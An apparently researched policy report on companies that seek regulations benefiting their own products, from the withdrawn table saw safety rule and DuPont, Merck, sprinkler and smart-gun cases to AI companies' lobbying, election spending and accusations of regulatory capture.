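On 20 August the Commission announced that it would drop the table saw rule and five other proposals. In April Trump had ordered Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, to find federal regulations that harmed competition. Ferguson (2025), in *Anticompetitive Regulations Ferguson Letter*, endorsed the withdrawal on 16 September. He stated that the views were his own, although press reports treated the letter as an FTC recommendation to drop the rule. The letter came too late to influence the safety agency's decision, but his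 review may have influenced it while the review was under way.

Ferguson's account of the rule was poor. He wrote that recent reporting had "revealed" that the sole patent holder proposed it, citing an opinion column in the *Wall Street Journal*. But Gass's petition had been public since 2003, and the Commission itself wrote and proposed the rule. Ferguson also dated the proposal to the Biden administration and did not mention the 2017 version. SawStop's owner was also not clearly the only patent holder, since Feldman had addressed Felder in 2023 as the holder of some of the relevant patents.

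The formal withdrawal took effect on 29 September. The only reason the Commission gave in the Federal Register was that it no longer intended to issue final rules on the proposals.

### The reasons and the evidence

In August, Feldman's Commission gave fuller reasons in CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025). It objected to rules that raise costs, restrict choice, reduce competition or "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors", but did not say which objection applied to which rule. It also said Congress had told it not to finish certain rules, but CPSC (2026) linked that instruction to off-highway vehicles, not saws. For table saws, the agency said in 2026 that it had prevented a "de facto monopoly" for a foreign patent holder and "extraordinary costs" for small businesses, contractors and hobbyists.

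The worry about competition was legitimate. Feldman had raised it while in the minority, and SawStop's suit against Felder had since strengthened it. The rule's text set a performance standard, so the claim that it "would have mandated a single patented" technology was wrong. In practice, though, most manufacturers might have needed a licence from SawStop.

The agency published no new estimate to replace the one in which benefits far exceeded costs. In the same August statement, it rescinded its guidance on the value of a statistical life, the dollar amount an agency assigns to each death avoided. That change has little bearing on table saws, because nearly all of the projected benefit came from preventing nonfatal injuries.

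The argument about foreign advantage is the weakest. SawStop is an Oregon company with a German owner, and Bosch, which fought the rule, is also German. If the law had allowed Bosch to sell its saw, the argument would have favoured neither company.

None of these statements contained new evidence about saws, such as a later injury count, another test of AIM or an explanation of the special study. Feldman could have given good reasons for the withdrawal by citing the unresolved finding on the guard, showing how small the net benefit might be if that finding was right, and pointing out that SawStop had still not committed to licensing its other patents. A later commission could then have tested those reasons. As it is, anyone who revives the rule will face the same unanswered questions.

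### The disclosure rule dropped with it

One of the other five proposals concerned people like Gass. In September 2023 the Commission had proposed that anyone who petitions it for a rule, gives oral testimony or takes part in its adjudicative hearings should disclose financial interests, sources of funding and certain corporate affiliations. It received two comments on the proposal and took no further action.

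CPSC's *Disclosure of Interests in Commission Proceedings* (2025) explains that the requirement might discourage people from taking part, duplicated existing federal requirements (which it does not name) and raised free speech concerns. It adds that commissioners could evaluate testimony well enough under the current rules. These points are arguable. A woodworker who wants to describe an accident shouldn't need a lawyer to fill in the forms, but an exemption for individuals with nothing to gain would have solved much of that problem.

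The rule would have changed little for Gass, because everyone knew he owned the patents. It could have helped with witnesses whose backers were less obvious. The commissioners would have known, for example, if SawStop had paid for injured woodworkers to testify or a manufacturer had paid for an expert. But the proposal covered petitions, oral testimony and adjudications, not the written comments in which companies on both sides of the table saw dispute supplied much of their evidence. Commissioners who know that a petitioner owns a patent also still don't know what he will charge for it.

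Even so, it is awkward for an agency to reject one rule because its advocate stood to profit and, on the same day, drop another that would have required advocates to disclose their financial interests.

### Reactions and the states

The National Consumers League, which had campaigned for the table saw rule, accused the Commission of choosing "less safety and more amputations". The League's *CPSC Abandons Critical Safety Rulemakings, Leaving Consumers at Risk* asked Congress to impose the withdrawn standards by law. Adams's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’* reports that after Ferguson's letter, the League's chief executive, Sally Greenberg, accused the FTC of putting manufacturers' profits ahead of people's safety. Like Ferguson, she mentioned only one side's profits. She also called the standard technology neutral, which was true of its wording.

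Supporters have since turned to the states. In April 2026 a bill in Minnesota's House proposed to limit the import, manufacture or sale of certain table saws, and a similar bill followed in the Senate in May. The Senate bill had one sponsor, a Democrat, according to LegiScan's *Comments* (2026). By early June neither bill had moved beyond referral to a committee. California's 2012 bill got further, winning a state senate committee's approval before it failed.

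The removed commissioners' prospects have worsened. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled a 1930s precedent that had limited a president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The law firm Keller and Heckman expects the ruling to favour the president in the dispute over the consumer commissioners too (*Supreme Court Rules FTC Commissioner Can Be Fired*). If so, a future table saw rule could depend as much on who is president as on the evidence.

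### Whether either outcome was capture

Carpenter and Moss count regulation as captured only if an industry intended, and plausibly caused, a shift away from the public interest. The 2017 and 2023 proposals don't fit this definition well, because the rule served the public under the Commission's main assumptions. A critic would first have to show that the modular guard works, or that AIM costs far more than staff believed.

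Staff favoured the rule in places, putting an inflated range of benefits in the opening pages and giving one sentence to the calculation in which most of the benefit disappears. But nothing suggests that SawStop caused this, and an agency under its control would hardly have taken 20 years or ordered the study that produced the best evidence against the rule. The Commission also failed to get a binding promise on licences, which left SawStop free to raise its price. That looks more like capture, but Adler's explanation, that the Commission had no power to demand such a promise, accounts for it at least as well.

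The withdrawal fits part of the definition better, because it gave the manufacturers what they had wanted since 2003 and, by the agency's last estimate, corrected for its error, cost the public at least $1.11 billion a year in net benefits. But there is no proof that the manufacturers caused it. Feldman already opposed the proposal, the president had removed its supporters in a wider fight over independent agencies, and the Commission dropped five unrelated proposals at the same time, including one on aerosol dusters. The Commission would probably have withdrawn the rule even without the Power Tool Institute's lobbying.

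Evidence of the manufacturers' dealings with the Commission in the summer of 2025 could change that judgement. In June the agency invited suggestions for reducing the burden of its rules and practices, and it stopped taking them on 11 August, nine days before the announcement. If manufacturers asked for the withdrawal in a submission or a meeting, that would show intent and action. A critic would still need some evidence that Feldman would otherwise have kept the proposed rule.

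## Other makers who sought mandates for their own products

The table saw dispute is only one case, and no government put the rule into force, so we can't tell from it how often a mandate that enriches its advocate also serves the public. Three other campaigns got further. A chemical company backed limits on its own product, a drug company lobbied states to require its vaccine, and sprinkler manufacturers helped change the American model building code. A New Jersey handgun law had no obvious manufacturer behind it, but it illustrates what can happen when a mandate depends on someone selling the product first.

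### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont owned more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but it argued against regulation for the next twelve years.

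In September 1986 DuPont came out in support of international limits on CFCs. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve production by 2000, and in March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

DuPont said its position on CFCs followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, agree that the science mattered but argue that DuPont was also pursuing its economic interests. CFCs had become a poor business because an American ban on most aerosol uses had left the industry with too many factories and kept prices flat for over a decade. The substitutes were likely to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies could make them. If they replaced only 40 percent of the old volume at five times the price, revenue would double. But customers would not pay that much while CFCs were legal, so the market for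 substitutes depended on government regulation. Greenpeace's critique, *Du Pont*, goes further and accuses the company of having always planned to dominate the replacement market once regulation came.

The dates don't fit that accusation well. DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, the company helped organise an industry alliance to resist them. It later stopped funding research on alternatives. So the hope of selling substitutes can't by itself explain why DuPont changed its position in 1986.

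DuPont supported a treaty when it did because the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 had made strict American regulation likely. American manufacturers had already lost about a fifth of the world market because of the aerosol ban, while European companies kept selling, and a treaty would bind the Europeans too. DuPont's own scientists had also concluded in 1986 that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. The substitutes probably explain why DuPont could afford to support a treaty.

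A DuPont executive told Congress that nobody had discussed money in the week of the 1988 decision. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe found that management had already moved decisively towards substitutes in 1986. Some observers suspected that expiring patents were the real reason, but company officials denied this.

DuPont also wanted a weaker measure than the one governments eventually adopted. It preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted 10, and after the Montreal Protocol it still said the science did not justify immediate cuts. It pressed for a faster timetable only after it had committed itself to the substitutes.

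DuPont then profited less than it had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, instead of waiting for DuPont's replacement. Congress taxed the windfall profits from CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes, which also damaged ozone. The treaty limited CFCs without requiring a particular replacement, so customers could buy alternatives that DuPont didn't sell. Saw manufacturers would have had much less freedom if SawStop's patents covered every practical way of passing the Commission's test.

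According to INSEAD (2026), a business school that uses the episode for teaching, DuPont's decision sped up the industry's transformation and eventually helped the ozone layer heal.

### Merck and the HPV vaccine

Human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted infection, causes about 36,000 cancers a year in the United States, according to *A comprehensive review of HPV vaccination policies in the United States* (Mohamed and Karimi, 2026). In June 2006 federal regulators approved Merck's Gardasil, which was at first the only HPV vaccine on the market. It protected against the two strains that cause seven in ten cervical cancers.

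Baron (2008), in *Responsible Lobbying?*, puts the vaccine's price at $360 for three injections and its projected sales at $1 billion a year, with billions more if states made vaccination compulsory. About two million American girls turn 11 each year, so at that price a requirement in every state would have brought in at most about $720 million a year, including sales to some girls who would have been vaccinated anyway.

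Merck lobbied in more than 20 states for laws that would require girls to have its HPV vaccine to attend school. It helped draft bills, and legislators relied on it heavily for scientific information. In January 2007 the Associated Press reported that Merck was also funding the campaign through Women in Government, a group of female state legislators.

Merck suspended its lobbying for Gardasil mandates in February 2007. Its medical director for vaccines said the company's role had become "a distraction", according to MPR News' *Merck suspends lobbying for mandate for its vaccine against cervical cancer* (2007). Pink Sheet's *Merck Halts Gardasil Lobbying Efforts Following Discussions With ACIP, AAP* (2007) reports that the decision followed talks with the federal government's vaccine advisers and the American Academy of Pediatrics. The governor of Texas had already ordered a mandate, which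 the state's legislature revoked. By 2010, more than 20 jurisdictions had considered a requirement, but only Virginia and the District of Columbia had passed one.

Cochrane's *What are the benefits and risks of different human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines*, a review of 225 studies, concludes that the vaccine probably reduces cervical cancer by around 80 percent in people vaccinated by age 16.

Whether a school requirement gets more children vaccinated depends on how easily parents can opt out. UCLA Health's *School HPV vaccine policies could result in higher vaccination rates* compares three jurisdictions with their neighbours.

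| Jurisdiction with a requirement | Adolescents vaccinated | Neighbours without one |
|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island (since 2015) | 91% | 78% |
| District of Columbia (since 2009) | 89% | 72% |
| Virginia (since 2008) | 68% | 72% |

Virginia lets parents refuse this vaccine without documentation. Mohamed and Karimi report that vaccination in the District of Columbia rose by about 11 percentage points among girls and 20 among boys after parents had to start filing refusals every year instead of once.

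But neighbouring states differ in other ways. Rhode Island, for example, also buys vaccines for children whatever their insurance. A better estimate comes from a study of 240,616 adolescents that compared changes over time in places with and without a mandate. It found that mandates raised the share with at least one dose by 6.4 percentage points among girls and 3.4 among boys, according to Omnicuris' *School entry mandates adolescent HPV vaccination uptake* (2026). These gains are much smaller than the gaps between Rhode Island or the District and their neighbours.

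### Who paid the sprinkler voters

The International Code Council is a private body that writes model building codes, which most American states and cities adopt, often with changes. In September 2008 its members voted to require fire sprinklers in new one- and two-family houses from 2011. Sprinklers spray water on a fire before firefighters arrive. The requirement also meant that manufacturers would sell sprinklers for every new house built to the code.

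A committee of the council had recommended against the change, but members could overrule it at the meeting, where only those physically present could vote. According to Walls & Ceilings' *Fire Sprinkler Mandate Sweeps to Victory* (2008), some 900 fire officials arrived and the measure passed by 1,283 votes to 470. About 6 percent of the roughly 28,000 eligible members voted.

The home builders' association appealed. Builder's *NAHB Contests ICC Vote Mandating Fire Sprinklers* reports its complaint that a coalition of sprinkler manufacturers, installers and fire officials had paid for supporters to travel to the meeting. The builders themselves had paid the travel costs of "no" voters at the previous sprinkler vote in 2007, according to JLC, and they also helped fund building officials' attendance in 2008.

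The payments could have decided the result. If all 900 fire officials voted yes and none would have come without the money, the requirement would have lost 383 to 470 without the payments. That assumption is extreme, because some officials would have paid their own way, and the calculation leaves out the people the builders' money brought to the meeting. The council's appeals board unanimously rejected the builders' complaint, and an attempt to remove the requirement in 2009 failed.

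The rule could be a good one even if the vote was bought. Firefighters had their own reasons to want sprinklers, and in Yandle's terms they were the Baptists to the manufacturers' bootleggers. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Builders fight proposed home sprinkler requirement*, the builders objected to the rule itself on the grounds that modern houses already had enough safety features. This objection resembles the saw manufacturers' argument about the modular guard and deserves the same attention, because the rule covers only new houses.

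Most states left the sprinkler requirement out when they adopted the code, while California and Maryland kept it. Fires in homes with sprinklers have lower death rates, but those homes also tend to be newer and to have working smoke alarms. A fair test would compare new homes with sprinklers to new homes without them.

### New Jersey's handgun trigger

A personalised handgun, or smart gun, fires only for an authorised user. A 2002 New Jersey law provided that about 30 months after such a gun went on sale anywhere in the country, the state's dealers could sell no other kind of handgun.

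Bryan Miller, who then ran the gun-control group Ceasefire New Jersey, helped lead the campaign for the law. WHYY's *A Jersey mystery* reports that he saw the technology mainly as a way to prevent accidental deaths, especially of children, and also hoped it would reduce suicides and illegal sales. No manufacturer seems to have led the lobbying. But the first company to sell a qualifying gun stood to gain a great deal, since its model might for a while have been the only handgun New Jersey's shops could legally sell.

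The law gave opponents a reason to stop anyone from selling the first personalised handgun. In 2014 a shop in California and another in Maryland planned to stock the Armatix iP1, a pistol that fires only near a special watch worn by the shooter. Both dropped their plans after many people protested. *Personalized Handgun Law Backfires* (Pico, 2017) reports that the Maryland shop's owner received death threats. Later that year New Jersey's attorney general concluded that the Armatix did not meet the law's definition of a personalised handgun (NRA-ILA, *Attorney General Issues Report that Smart Gun Law is Not Triggered*, 2014), so the sales that protesters had blocked would not have triggered the mandate.

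Pico thinks the law entrenched the standstill in smart guns but notes that the gun lobby had never been keen on them. The firearms industry's trade group said it opposed the mandate, not the technology, according to GBH's *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014). Demand might have been weak without the law, so nobody can say how many sales it prevented. The law clearly failed to achieve its purpose, though. Giffords' *Smart Guns in New Jersey* reports that it was in effect from 2003 to 2019 and the state never implemented it. Its replacement requires dealers to offer a personalised handgun once the state has approved one, and lets them keep selling ordinary handguns.

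### What four cases can support

| | CFC limits | HPV vaccine | Home sprinklers | Smart guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Ozone loss | Cervical and other cancers | House fires | Accidental shootings, suicide |
| Product | Substitute chemicals | Gardasil | Sprinkler systems | Personalised handguns |
| Maker's possible gain | Prices 5–10 times higher, few rivals | Up to about $720 million a year | Sales in every new house built to the code | A temporary monopoly in one state |
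| What the maker did | Opposed limits, then backed a treaty | Lobbied in 20+ states, partly through a legislators' group | Helped pay voters' travel | No known leading role |
| Outcome | Worldwide phase-out | Two mandates by 2010 | In the model code, but most states left it out | Never implemented, replaced in 2019 |
| Whether it worked | Yes | Yes where refusal takes effort, little effect in Virginia | Probably saves lives; size of the gain in new houses unclear | No |

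DuPont and Merck both expected to make a lot of money, and both were promoting something that prevents serious harm. These cases refute the idea that a mandate must be bad if the maker profits from it, but they are very little evidence of how often such mandates are good. If half of all mandates sought by makers were bad, two picked at random would both be good a quarter of the time.

These four cases are also not a random sample. All are famous enough for scholars or journalists to have followed them for years, and the ozone treaty is famous largely because it succeeded. Probably no one would study a manufacturer that quietly got a useless device into a state building code. All four cases also involved a real hazard. Replacing one of them with the power plant scrubbers that Yandle described would have made the record look worse.

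A commissioner could have learned more about the likely effects of these laws from how they were written than from who had lobbied for them. Virginia and the District of Columbia required the same vaccine and got different results, partly because one made refusal easier. New Jersey's legislators tied their mandate to the product's first sale, which let opponents block the mandate by preventing that sale.

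### Whether the lobbying backfired

Merck's campaign probably reduced support somewhat for the vaccine requirement it sought. John Welch, a Virginia legislator who did not oppose the vaccine itself, said that a bill "brought forward by a drug company" was a red flag, according to The Washington Times (2007). But he expected the bill to pass, and Virginia did adopt the requirement. Other critics objected that the vaccine was new or worried that it would encourage promiscuity, and they would have opposed the requirement no matter who proposed it.

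The best experiment on the subject doesn't isolate the lobbying. Gollust, Dempsey and colleagues (2010), in *Controversy Undermines Support For State Mandates On The Human Papillomavirus Vaccine*, showed 598 Americans one of two invented news reports about a proposed mandate. Support was 37.3 percent among those who read that politicians and medical experts backed it, and 22.8 percent among those who read that they disagreed. Neither version gave the opponents' reasons or said that a manufacturer had lobbied for the law. Part of the gap may also come from the first report, since a claim of unanimous support could have raised approval above its usual level. (Dempsey served on an advisory board for Merck, which the paper discloses.)

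The researchers found no loss of support for vaccines in general. But The Society Pages (2015) describes research in which people newly exposed to stories about the political conflict over HPV vaccination became less supportive of vaccines generally. If that result is right, a clumsy campaign for one vaccine could somewhat reduce support for others.

Merck's lobbying was also only partly open. Some of the money went through a legislators' group, and a news agency brought this to wide attention. The episode is therefore better evidence against hidden lobbying than against openly asking for a rule and disclosing what the company would earn from it. DuPont was more open about its position, but its rivals were still suspicious. European producers feared it had made a breakthrough in substitutes, and at first accepted only a cap loose enough to let production grow. But the case for a phase-out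 became much stronger once the industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years. Regulators could not easily have got that admission from anyone but the manufacturers.

The Maryland shop's owner received death threats over a New Jersey mandate that no manufacturer is known to have campaigned for. People who dislike being compelled may react badly to a rule no matter who asks for it. Researchers could test how much a maker's lobbying adds to the backlash by repeating the vaccine experiment with two reports that differ only in whether they mention the company's campaign.

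## What AI companies ask of governments and who calls it capture

AI companies ask for rules in public, and they also pay lobbyists, fund election campaigns and draft bills in private. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for limits again. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Anthropic's plan "regulatory capture".

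### What each company asks for and pays for

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks for the most. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for a law that requires risk assessments, testing and audits, places outside evaluators inside the companies, and limits how fast AI can build its own successors. He rejects a halt to development.

The company's spending fits that position. It nearly tripled its federal lobbying spending to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that the company also gave $40 million, about 11 times as much, to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

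*网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, summarises a December post in which Amodei himself described the less visible work. When California was considering an AI safety bill called SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote several alternative structures for it, drafted most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and called the governor. After California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025, Anthropic pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He also credits the company with a key role in Illinois's law. Federal lobbying reports don't cover lobbying of state governments, so none of this would have appeared in them.

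In the fight over SB 1047, AI companies had to take sides on a specific bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic said after the amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. Amodei says he had thought a veto was almost certain unless at least one big AI company was neutral or supportive.

OpenAI's record is less consistent. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But in 2023, while Altman was touring the world asking for regulation, *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied to keep general-purpose models like its own out of the "high-risk" category in the EU's AI Act. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, the company asked the federal government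 to override state AI laws. Brockman has been one of the main donors to Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes state regulation of AI.

Brockman's money is not OpenAI's, and most of the network's spending came before the company's appeals in September and November. OpenAI's leaders may have changed their minds. If so, the network's remaining money should not go toward fighting the kind of limits they now request.

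Google DeepMind has asked for less, and in vaguer terms. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. DeepMind is part of Google, which spent about $6.5 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, roughly its usual amount. Google lobbies on many subjects, so the total is weak evidence of what it wants for AI, but a company campaigning hard for a new law would probably spend more than usual.

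VandeHei and Allen do not list Meta among the companies that appealed for limits. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, more than any other big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). In 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI and set up its own political committees for state elections. Its conduct is more consistent with its public statements than OpenAI's is.

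The policy position of Musk's company xAI is hard to classify. Musk backed SB 1047 and later the direction of Amodei's September plan, but xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU code. SpaceX now owns xAI, so its lobbying reports combine work on AI with work on rockets and satellites.

| Company | Public position, autumn 2026 | Federal lobbying | Election money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mandatory audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits | $3.53m, January–June | $40m to Public First Action |
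| OpenAI | Limits on superintelligence, shared safety standards | $2.22m, January–June | An executive and investors largely fund Leading the Future |
| Google DeepMind | A global pact on human control | About $6.5m, January–June, for all of Google | – |
| Meta | No comparable appeal | $5.9m, July–September | Its own committees for state races |
| xAI | Musk backs a slower pace | Part of SpaceX | – |

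The filings are only roughly accurate. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million that quarter, which would leave $2.9 million for Nvidia. But Stan also reports that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia, which fits these totals only if OpenAI spent less than $300,000. The two counts probably treat payments to outside lobbying firms differently.

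A bigger problem is that federal reports list the subjects a company lobbied on but not which side it took. Anthropic and Meta could report work on the same bill while one lobbied for it and the other against it.

### Two networks on opposite sides

Election money is easier to interpret because the committees say whom they support. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future wants to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Its backers include Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First uses Anthropic's money to support the other side.

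The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to an analysis of campaign finance records in Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42 percent, supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature and lost his race for Congress in Manhattan. Earle puts spending in support of Bores by groups affiliated with Anthropic at $10 million. If both counts cover the same spending, the other side spent about $11 million.

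Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost in the general election, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation. That overstates what the results can show, since only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Money spent on candidates who would win anyway can still earn their goodwill.

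Sledge also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules. If it did, that would be more serious than the size of the budget, because voters can't discount a message if they don't know who paid for it.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers and a few individuals gave a combined total of more than $180 million before the midterms. The total is a fair measure of how much the industry can spend but not of its influence in any one direction, because some of the money was spent to counter the rest. Anthropic's $40 million contradicts the head of one AI safety group, who told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

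None of these sums is large for the companies involved. Campaign Legal Center reports that investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, so Anthropic donated about $1 for every $25,000 of its value. If a law changed that value by 0.01%, the difference would be more than twice what the company gave. The donations show which side Anthropic is on, but they are too small to show that it is making a sacrifice.

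### Who makes the accusation

Sacks first accused Anthropic of capture in October 2025, when he was the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. After an Anthropic co-founder published an essay about his fears of AI, Sacks wrote on X that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said hurt startups. Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

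A year later Sacks made a more specific criticism, in a post about an Anthropic-written bill circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as writing that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but he said the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. In November he added that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a big lab can absorb but a small developer can't.

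The argument about fixed costs is economically sound. If compliance cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20 percent. But the larger company loses this advantage if the law exempts the smaller one, so the accusation of capture depends on where the law sets the threshold for exemption and whether anyone adjusts it as computing gets cheaper. Exemptions also have a drawback because, as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates worry about smaller models too, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

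Sacks is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in startups, so he has his own interests. In September he said that it was up to developers to ensure safety and that the fears were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. This makes his October post more informative, because in it he conceded something to a company he had spent a year attacking.

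Developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, make a related complaint. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in a spying campaign. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that people who wanted regulatory capture were using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta was the best-known American publisher of such models at the time, so it stood to lose from such rules. Many of the people who attacked Amodei's December post made the same argument, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻).

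Other critics start from Anthropic's finances. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that the company needs AI to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Both are claims about motive, like the Power Tool Institute's claim about Gass, and don't settle whether the rules are worth having. Noah (2026) addresses that question in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*. He thinks Trump is foolish to say no regulation is necessary, but also that nobody should leave regulation to Anthropic and OpenAI.

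Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when people called this hype or regulatory capture. His critics could cite the same essay, where he says that a coordinated slowdown would give the leading developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He was explaining, reasonably, why companies can't be expected to slow down alone, but his explanation also means that a rule binding everyone would protect the position of whoever is ahead.

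Anthropic also promised in that essay to give outside evaluators access like its employees have, and called on governments to require the same of other companies. Like SawStop, Anthropic would gain from a rule that made its rivals match what it already does, but it has no patent on giving evaluators access.

### The leaked bill

The bill that Sacks attacked in October also drew criticism from people who want stronger regulation. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that the bill would override too much state law in exchange for a weak federal standard. He also thought it made dangerous models too hard to block, and wrote that this part looked like "choosing to prioritize their business interests".

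Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft only put the company's published framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices. He said Anthropic had argued since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong national standard. He also said the company would rewrite the section on state law to match its intentions.

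Amodei went further in December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he had not read the text and that he said his team had gone beyond its task. He conceded that the section on state law was too broad. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), he now wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed.

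In the one case where outsiders have seen what Anthropic gave to Congress, the text was more favorable to AI companies than Anthropic's public position. Careless drafting or a willingness to trade away state laws could explain the difference. Mowshowitz points out that people who circulate a bill are normally assumed to want what is in it. Amodei was answering Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who had written that Anthropic must now be judged by what it does. Which bills Anthropic supports in 2027 will be better evidence than either man's account of 2026.

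Sacks thought the bill covered too many companies, while Mowshowitz thought it required too little of them. A large developer could benefit on both counts from a law that burdens smaller competitors and overrides stricter state rules. But Congress has not passed the bill. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws, only a voluntary accord that the labs had signed at the White House. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, critics who allege federal capture cannot yet point to a change in policy, unless they mean that the industry has prevented one.

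The states are a better place to look for evidence of capture. A critic has to prove intent and action, and Amodei's own account of Illinois supplies both. The critic must still show that the law serves Anthropic at the public's expense.

### What researchers have found

The best-known academic study of the question is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024). Wei and colleagues asked 17 experts on AI policy which outcomes in the United States would amount to capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The table shows how many of the 17 interviews each of the most common channels of influence came up in.

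| Channel of influence | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Status and prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts mostly feared that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. This fear is closer to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture than to Sacks's charge that a company is using strict rules to shut out competitors.

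The study records what 17 AI policy experts worried about in 2024. Nobody compared their impressions with what happened to particular laws, and they may share the same blind spots, so the study can't show how often the worry was justified.

Later work has mostly looked at money and access. In 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reported that AI model makers got separate workshops with the drafters of the EU's code of practice, while other participants did not. The 2026 studies by Campaign Legal Center, Sledge and the Project On Government Oversight track spending. They establish that companies tried to influence policy, but not that they succeeded or that the public was worse off as a result.

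SB 1047 would be a good subject for a stronger study. The successive versions of the bill and letters from several companies are public. A researcher could list every change each company requested, record which ones the legislature made, and ask independent experts who don't know the source of each request whether the change would make the bill better or worse. If the legislature adopted Anthropic's harmful requests as readily as its helpful ones, that would be evidence of capture.

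### Companies that sell the safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI, and a safety law would mainly raise their costs. A company that sells safeguards, such as age checks, labels for AI-generated images or audits, resembles SawStop more closely.

In 2019 the British government abandoned a plan to make pornography websites verify their users' ages. In January 2020 the BBC reported that four British suppliers of age checks were suing the government for about £3 million in damages. They had invested in systems for the market the law was going to create, and their claim shows that they expected to profit from the rule.

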